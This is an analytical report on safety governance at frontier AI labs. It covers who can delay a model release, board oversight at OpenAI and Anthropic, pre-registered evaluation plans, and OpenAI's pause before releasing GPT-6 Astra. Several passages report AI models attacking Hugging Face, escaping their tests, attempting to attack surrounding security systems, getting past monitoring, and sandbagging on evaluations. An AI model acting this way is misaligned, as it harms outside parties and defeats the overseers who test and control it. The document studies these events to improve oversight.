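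The February 2025 version of the framework was more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute, it listed bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council. Google (2026) reports in its annual account of responsible AI work that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. But readers of the framework can't tell whether this forum is the "governance function", who sits on it, or whether a safety specialist there can block a release.

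A researcher at GovAI made the same complaint in a generally favourable commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new section leaves open who could stop a release, what path an escalated concern would follow, and how the company would settle a dispute between teams. The institute also found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit.

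If a company never publishes who must approve a release, outsiders can't find out whether that person or body approved it, even though roles may well be clear inside the company. Google, for example, has large legal and compliance departments, and an evaluator there may know exactly whom to call. Publishing who must approve releases would reveal nothing useful to a rival or a terrorist.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

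OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. It moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that preparedness work was by then spread across several teams working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

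OpenAI kept the Preparedness name. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, includes a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI also listed Preparedness among its safety teams in its answers for the AI Safety Index.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web, which relayed the report, added that nobody appeared to have lost their job and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

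OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

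The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ over whether specialists in separate teams who share a boss still count as one team. For the evaluators, it matters more whether anyone below the head of safety still has the job of looking at all the risks together. The Next Web concluded that no single team now has that job. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group both see everything.

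Organising the work by subject helps because a biologist who works alongside the people building biology safeguards will understand those safeguards better than a generalist would. But some dangers arise from a combination of abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model that has strong hacking skills and can act for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The models that escaped from their tests in July came close to this. OpenAI's statement named leaders for the three categories that the framework tracks most closely, but none for long-range autonomy or for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Others at OpenAI do work on deceptive models, so the gap may be only in the statement.

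The new arrangement also depends heavily on one manager, Jain. Findings she presses will reach the Safety Advisory Group with her authority behind them, but if she is overworked or leaves, three sets of evaluators will lose their advocate at once.

### Would it be better to weave safety into development?

Companies that break up a separate safety team often argue that safety should be part of everyone's job. A separate team may first see a model when it is nearly finished, too late to change much, and engineers may come to regard safety as somebody else's problem. A separate team is also easy to deprive of resources, as happened to the Superalignment team. Evaluators who work with the developers can test early and often, including before staff start using a model. That would make it easier to assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads widely among employees, as the Future of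 Life Institute urged OpenAI to do.

The known incidents at OpenAI suggest, however, that a lack of knowledge was rarely the problem. Testers noticed that the sycophantic update to GPT-4o felt wrong. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned that monitoring was too weak. Managers went ahead in both cases. Closer contact with the developers would not have helped much, but a boss with less to lose from a delay might have.

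This evidence is biased toward cases in which managers ignored a warning. If a remote evaluation team misses a danger because nobody told it about a change in training, there may be no dispute and nothing to leak, so the public is less likely to hear about it.

A made-up example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose evaluators inside the development teams notice 90% of serious problems but get only 60% of those to the decision-makers intact, because their managers want to launch. The decision-makers then learn of 54% of serious problems. With a separate team that notices only 70% but gets 90% of those through, they would learn of 63%. The embedded evaluators would do better than the separate team if the lab protected them well enough to pass on more than 70% of what they noticed. Nobody has measured these rates at a lab, and they probably vary a lot between teams.

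A lab can get most of the benefits of both access and independence by seating evaluators with the developers but having a risk executive set the evaluators' pay and receive their reports. The evaluators could attend the developers' meetings and use their tools. The development team should build safeguards and run routine tests, but someone who didn't build the safeguards should decide whether they are good enough.

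### The EU code's division of responsibility

The European Union has come closest to prescribing an arrangement. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Measure 8.1 asks each company to assign four kinds of responsibility for "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause:

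- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or to a suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process works.

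The code bars the executive in charge of monitoring from also running research or product development. That executive would be a natural boss for evaluators, outside the model-building teams, although the code doesn't require evaluators to report to them. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan could hardly fill the monitoring role as well, so the company may need someone else for it.

Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities should also get suitable staff, money, computing power and information. Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a healthy attitude to risk. The measure's examples, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute, include protection from retaliation and enough structural independence for people to assess risks objectively. These are only examples, so a company could sign the code and choose others.

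Copying the code's structure would not take much effort, since METR (2025) has published an example framework based on it, with separate parts on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Yet the labs' public documents don't follow that structure closely. The institute found no internal or external audit function in Google DeepMind's or Meta's framework, and only security audits in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The companies may have given European regulators details they haven't published.

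OpenAI has given oversight in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. This makes legal sense because the Irish company provides OpenAI's models in the EU. But the parent company's leadership decides whether to release a model, and a subsidiary's board seldom defies its parent. OpenAI's framework doesn't describe what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with a release decision.

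### What an internal auditor would check

The code's assurance role resembles a proposal in Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), made two years before companies could sign the code. Schuett argued that AI labs should set up a team that reports to the board and examines how well the company manages its risks. He started from the "three lines" scheme that many large companies use. The first line builds and runs the product and manages its risks from day to day. The second sets risk controls and checks that the first follows them. The third, internal audit, checks the other two and tells the board what it finds.

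Evaluators belong to the first line if they work for the model builders, and to the second if they work for a risk executive. In either case, they cannot give the board an impartial opinion on the evaluation process, because they are part of it. While evaluators measure what a model can do, an auditor would check whether the lab tested every model that its policy covers, whether the evaluators got the computing time they were promised, and whether managers turned down requests for more time more often as launches approached. Answering many of these questions requires reviewing a year of launches, which an evaluator with a deadline has no time to do.

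Anthropic ran such a check when it reviewed its policy's first year, and its record of changes to the policy lists shortfalls it found (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days past the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Others were not designed to show that a model was a safe distance below a threshold, as the policy required. The company judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

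Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and six months may well be the better interval. But the company wrote the rule, broke it, decided that the breach was minor and then relaxed the rule. An internal auditor who was not responsible for the missed deadline could have given the board a second opinion. Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions about risk were right.

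Schuett also saw internal audit as somewhere employees could take concerns. An internal auditor could have investigated the two OpenAI employees' complaint about weak monitoring and taken it to the board without asking the executives who had received it, though the board might not have acted in time.

He acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the whole arrangement depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. That last problem is serious at an AI lab, where someone who can judge an elicitation method could probably earn more by building models. Audits are also too slow for many disputes. In the 52% case, an auditor might discover six months later that the evaluators should have had their week. By then the launch would have happened, and the finding would help only with the next one.

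### Deadlines from the White House

American companies face political pressure to set up some of these functions quickly. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

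The dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Forming a safety team will change little for most of the six, since they already have one. It could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, though it may have missed something because xAI had not answered its survey. A company could meet the deadline with a team in any of the four positions, including one that reports to the person responsible for the launch date.

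The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due in January, so some may agree on the scope and fee before anyone knows what the auditors must check. An auditor hired in December could spend January studying how the lab works, but if the contract limits the auditor to the company's existing procedures, the parties will have to renegotiate it once the standards come out. The standards would help evaluators most if they required each company to name the person who can delay a launch and to keep that person out of the product division.

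## What can a board do with a finding that management dislikes?

Directors can overrule a chief executive, so evaluators who lose an argument with management might hope to take it to the board. "Board access" can mean any of four powers, and some help evaluators much more than others:

- Directors have a right to receive the finding.
- They can question the evaluators without a manager in the room.
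- They can delay the release.
- They can replace the executives.

In the 52% case, directors who could only receive the finding would learn the score but could do little except complain. In a private conversation, they might also learn that management had refused to give the evaluators a week. The power to delay would let directors grant that week. The power to replace executives might make managers more careful, but it is too drastic for a dispute over one week.

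| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be told | The safety committee's chair gets whatever the company's directors get | The board and trustees get risk reports, normally after the decision | Meta's board has general oversight; the other two frameworks give the board no role |
| Question evaluators alone | Not in the agreements with the attorneys general | Staff criticism reaches the board in writing | Not described |
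| Delay a release | The committee can halt any release | Only by withholding approval from certain risk reports | Not described |
| Replace executives | The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | The trustees elect and remove most directors | Only through ordinary company law |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee that September, when the board made it independent, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair. OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release, and that company leaders would brief it on the tests of major models. The committee would therefore hear about findings from the people who wanted the launch.

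In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation and kept 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

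- The committee belongs to the foundation and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
- When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

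Delaware secured much the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also notify the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement. OpenAI's leadership would therefore find it harder to weaken this committee quietly than to replace the members of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

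The power to halt a release that is within the thresholds is especially useful to evaluators. In the 52% case, managers could argue that the true score was probably 49%, and they might be right, but the committee could still hold the model until the evaluators had finished.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about how the committee had used its power in May 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy groups that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. On many other occasions the committee also delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the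 formal delays.

These appear to be the only publicly known cases of a lab's directors delaying a release, and there is no known case of a board cancelling one. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter had some reason to present his committee as effective, because OpenAI was defending itself in court, but he was speaking under oath.

Directors may be able to help evaluators by asking questions. If a director asks why a report gives no margin of error, the evaluators get time to calculate one, and nobody has to overrule the chief executive.

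### How well is OpenAI keeping the conditions?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point review of the agreements. It judged that OpenAI was keeping or probably keeping most of them, but listed three as "potentially noncompliant". These were the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

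The attack on Hugging Face was the review's main reason for doubting the first. The review argued that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, but it did not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. That is a sensible job for the committee, but its oversight would have been more useful to the evaluators in June, when staff decided to let the test continue.

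The complaint about resources is easier to assess. The committee consists of a few part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's account of Kolter's testimony. The directors can't follow that much work without help, so they will mostly read what the company chooses to send them.

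The foundation could probably fix this itself. The California agreement requires the company to lend the foundation, free of charge, any staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could ask for two or three experienced evaluators to work full time for the committee, although they would need some assurance about their jobs when they returned to the company.

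Directors' outside interests are a harder problem. At the time of the review, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and by the review's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. These directors may be scrupulous, but some run businesses that would benefit if OpenAI released a better model on time.

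OpenAI has since dealt with one of the complaints. The agreements gave it a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and the review noted that it had not yet done so. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that same month. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

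OpenAI's own documents also don't fully reflect the agreements. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework dates from before the restructuring and doesn't mention that the committee can halt a release. Under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" rather than for approval. OpenAI has also not published the contract that contains the committee's approval right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. An evaluator can't tell from these documents whether the committee could stop a dangerous test as well as a release.

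### Releases that directors did not know about

A board's power to delay a release is of little use if safety findings never reach it. OpenAI's former directors complained of this. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review new models before release. The panel had no authority over OpenAI's directors, who had to ask management what the panel had approved.

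In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, according to Keach Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist* (2025). Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Hagey reports that nobody mentioned this at a six-hour board meeting, and that a director learned of it from an employee in the hallway afterwards. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the test had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that the test had included an early version of the model and that the panel had not reviewed it beforehand.

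Another dispute concerned OpenAI's 2023 launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had been dishonest about the launch. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. But Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman said about the review.

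The missed reviews may have mattered little for safety. In testimony about the Deployment Safety Board, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said the model in question had not posed a huge risk. She thought the company still needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She was right to worry about precedent, because directors who can't find out about a skipped review won't find out when the model is dangerous.

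The conditions of 2025 only partly solve this problem. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety. But in Hagey's account of the Indian test, management told the directors nothing, so he would have learned nothing from this right. The committee would do better with a right to receive the evaluators' final report directly from them, at the same time as management. It would also need a list of every model that people outside the company were using, because a model released without its tests has no report.

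### The directors who dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, according to Stokel-Walker. The two are hard to separate, because the directors doubted, among other things, what Altman told them about safety reviews. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the directors hurt both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left.

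David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk, said that a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. That is a sound account of a board's duty, but OpenAI's board could not make Altman's dismissal last without the staff's support. Campbell testified that she understood at the time that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. If employees who cared about safety wanted him back, the board had little chance of keeping him out.

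The contrast with Kolter's committee suggests that a company can absorb a delay more easily than a dismissal, although two delays and one dismissal are a small sample. A chief executive loses some time and pride when a board orders a delay, but he can accept it and keep working with the directors. Dismissing him threatens everyone whose shares or projects depend on him. Evaluators should therefore prefer a board that can easily order a short delay to one whose only strong power is a dismissal that would start a crisis.

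### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve a different problem, how to keep investors from controlling its board. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it special shares that can elect a growing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust is meant to have five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

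In 2024 an Anthropic researcher described the board as the company's third line of defence, with an independent view of important safety decisions. Critics objected that the board then consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person. The researcher replied that the trust would be able to choose three of five directors by that November, which would make the board reasonably independent. Both arguments had merit, but the trust had been slow to use its power. It gained the right to choose its first director in the autumn of 2023 and did not do so until May 2024.

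Two years later, in October 2026, the trust could choose four of Anthropic's seven directors but was still one short, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. Its three directors sat with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and an investor. If the six had split evenly over a release, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie, so the trust's directors could have lost the vote even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board.

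Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps the right to elect and remove most of the directors. A new share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient investors but does not protect evaluators from the founders, who include the chief executive.

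The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither works for Anthropic, and the trust elected both, so they are better placed than the Amodeis to hear a complaint about management. The prospectus says the committee helps oversee model safety, which is weaker than OpenAI's promise that its committee can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releases.

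The trustees can't easily step in themselves. Unless a risk report needs their approval, they would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to overrule the chief executive. In the 52% case they would have at most 14 days to do it.

Critics also doubt that the trustees would act. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trust's two newest members are the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's in October. People who have led large institutions may be good at resisting pressure, but they would need help judging a dispute over elicitation.

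Until the share offering, outsiders could not read the trust's terms. The published agreement gives them little power to enforce it. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the offering, that stake could cost as much as $150 billion, or somewhat less because non-voting shares don't count. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but evaluators can't.

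### Are directors any good at this?

Few directors could judge whether a virology test was well designed, but they usually don't have to. In the 52% case, they have to decide whether a week's delay is reasonable, which a careful person can do after hearing both sides. For harder questions they could hire an adviser, as company audit committees do. They should not vote on the score itself, for the same reason that the deficit was not something for Greece's statistical board to vote on.

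Boards also meet too rarely to hear most launch disputes in time. If a board meets every 91 days and launches fall at random, a 14-day dispute has about a 15% chance (14 / 91) of including a scheduled meeting. A small committee can meet by telephone, but someone has to call the meeting. A lab could let the head of the evaluation team do this, or require a meeting whenever management refuses a request for more time.

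The objection about shareholders applies differently to the two companies. An OpenAI director who opposed the extra week because it would hurt revenue would be breaking the company's charter. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so they are allowed to consider the cost. But the cost of a short delay is easy to exaggerate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and most of that would continue during a delay because customers would keep using the existing models. He also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

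Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that before approving any launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. This would show directors whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards. He also argues that anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their reasons before the release. If Anthropic adopted that rule and sent the reasons to its directors immediately, the directors could object before the release.

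The most serious objection is that management writes the summaries directors see. In the 52% case, "no clear crossing" would give directors no reason to ask about an extra week. Anthropic attaches staff criticism to its risk reports, which helps if directors receive the criticism in time and read it. Evaluators may also soften what they write for directors, as internal auditors did in Norman and colleagues' experiment, and a direct reporting line alone won't prevent that.

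Regular private meetings might make it easier for evaluators to raise complaints with the board. OpenAI's committee already reviews models before release, so it could spend the last half hour of each review with the evaluators and no managers. It would ask them every time whether they had wanted more tests and what management had said. Evaluators would not have to request a special meeting to make a complaint, and anyone with nothing to report could leave after five minutes.

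## Do thresholds and test plans fixed in advance bind a lab?

By the time a disputed score reaches a chief executive or a board committee, everyone knows which interpretation would delay the launch. A lab can make part of the decision earlier through a pre-commitment, which is a rule about tests, thresholds or consequences that it fixes before it knows the results. Statistical agencies similarly set the date of a jobs report before anyone knows the figures.

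A lab can fix six things in advance. If it fixes only the threshold, it can still get the result it wants by adjusting the other five. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fixes some of the six much more firmly than others.

| What to fix | In the 52% case | In OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Which questions, and which version of the model | Three areas of risk; staff choose the tests |
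| Elicitation | Which prompts and tools, and how many days of work | The strongest settings and best available tools, with no minimum time |
| Threshold | 50% | A description in words, plus an indicative score for each automated test |
| Unclear results | What happens at 48% or 52% | "Holistic judgment" of all the evidence |
| Consequence | More testing, more safeguards or a halt | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
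| Changes | Who may alter the plan, and until when | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |

The rule on unclear results is the loosest. OpenAI has a fair reason for it, since someone has to judge whether a test was sound before acting on its score. But a committee with that freedom can also discount a sound test because its result is inconvenient.

The rule on consequences also leaves the lab discretion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The newsletter AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also dropped the two lower levels, Low and Medium, from its original four-level scale. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique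 on the forum LessWrong, conceded that those levels might never have changed a decision but argued that they helped people judge how dangerous a model was.

### Five runs and one published score

Suppose the model in the 52% case has a true score of 52%, meaning the average it would get over endless repetitions of the test. The test has 156 questions, the same number as TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests. The standard error is then √(0.52 × 0.48 / 156), or 4 percentage points. The 50% threshold is 2 points below the true score, which is half a standard error, so on a normal curve a single run falls below the threshold about 31% of the time.

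Now suppose the evaluators run five independent variants of the test, with different prompts or tools, and the lab reports the lowest score. It will report a crossing only if all five variants reach 50%. The chance of that is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the lab will report a score below the threshold about 84% of the time. The reported score will average about 47%.

Real variants usually share questions, so they are not fully independent. If half of the random variation were common to all five, the lowest would fall below the threshold about 65% of the time, still twice the rate for a single run.

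Few people would openly choose the lowest of five scores. They are more likely to look for faults only in the high-scoring runs, then drop those runs because of an unusual prompt or a crashed tool.

| Rule for reporting | Chance that a true 52% reads below 50% | Chance that a true 48% reads above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 31% | 31% |
| The lowest of five | 84% | 0.3% |
| The average of five | 13% | 13% |
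| The highest of five | 0.3% | 84% |

Reporting the highest of the five scores can be justified, since an attacker would also use whichever method worked best. But the highest score is partly luck, so a lab that always reported it would raise many false alarms. The evaluators could instead find the strongest method on practice questions and then score it on fresh ones.

### What happened when heart trials had to register

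Medical researchers used to have the same freedom. A heart trial records deaths, strokes, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else, so researchers who chose the main outcome after seeing the data could often find something that had improved. Researchers now enter the main outcome in a public register before the trial begins, and any later change stays visible with its date.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome, only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

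This was a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to do better. But Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers running those trials had been free to switch their main outcome to that measure, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the old rate.

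An AI lab usually hopes for a low score, while the researchers running a drug trial hope for a benefit, but in both cases someone can choose among results after seeing them. Readers can check a medical paper against the public register, but a lab could quietly edit a plan kept only on its own servers. The lab should therefore give a copy to a third party.

### A registered plan for the 52% case

Before the model finished training, the evaluators could register a plan such as this:

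- They will test the final snapshot, in a version without the usual refusals.
- They will spend ten working days finding the best methods on practice questions, then run five variants on fresh questions and report every score.
- The average of the five will count.
- The lab will treat the threshold as crossed unless the average is at least two standard errors below 50%.
- A crossing will give the evaluators another week and hold the launch until the safety committee has judged the safeguards.
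- The evaluators may change the plan until the first scored run. After that they must report the results under both the old plan and the new one.

With this plan, the evaluators would not have to ask anyone for the extra week. Averaging five independent runs cuts the standard error to about 1.8 points, so the lab would clear the model only if it averaged below 46.4%. A model with a true score of 52% would be cleared about once in a thousand times. However, a model with a true score of 46%, safely below the threshold, would still count as having crossed it about 41% of the time. A lab might reasonably find that rate too high and choose a narrower margin, but it should choose the margin before it knows which model it will affect.

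Registering a plan in advance doesn't ensure that the plan is good, because a lab could register an easy threshold, a weak test or two days of elicitation and then follow the plan exactly. Managers who could no longer reinterpret a score would take more interest in how the evaluators drafted the plan. They would at least have to argue for a weak test on general grounds, before knowing whether the model would pass a stronger one.

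### How much OpenAI's tests moved before Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much a lab can change its tests and thresholds between models, sometimes for good reasons. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three tests and added three new ones. It called the new thresholds preliminary, based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them. It started work on replacements before it began testing Astra. But the card gives the new thresholds and Astra's scores together, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI settled the thresholds before it had the scores.

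The change probably didn't affect the result. Astra scored 0% on one retired test, which had a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, which had a threshold of 90%. It also missed the thresholds on all four current tests, by a wide margin on the three new ones. Readers can check this only because OpenAI published results for the retired tests one last time, which a registered plan would have required it to do.

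OpenAI also had a good reason to retire one of those tests. The model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier snapshots inferred that only one would, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. A plan fixed in advance shouldn't force evaluators to keep using a test with a flaw like that.

Another of Astra's biology results depended entirely on a scoring rule. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, which had a threshold of 80%. It had refused many of the questions, though, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure, as it had in earlier system cards. That practice worked like a registered rule, because OpenAI could have put Astra on either side of the threshold if it had been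 free to pick a scoring method each time.

### The Astra slowdown, step by step

Astra's cyberattack ability was the hardest public test so far of OpenAI's written thresholds. The company was already under pressure because its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its later accounts, especially *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), let readers separate what it did in response to that attack from what it did in response to Astra's test results.

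| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | The attack |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra; paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls | Astra's test results |
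| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads on hold; announced that it would revise its framework | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New training safeguards |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Leadership's decision |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause.

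Before releasing Astra, OpenAI required protection against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and added monitoring that can stop the model while it is working.

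Little is publicly known about who decided. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. OpenAI's August statements don't name the person who ordered the pause or mention the directors' Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely", adding "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

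The length of the delay is also uncertain because OpenAI had not published a launch date. Some of the 27 days between the August announcement and the release would have passed even without a delay.

### Was it the threshold, the attack or the market?

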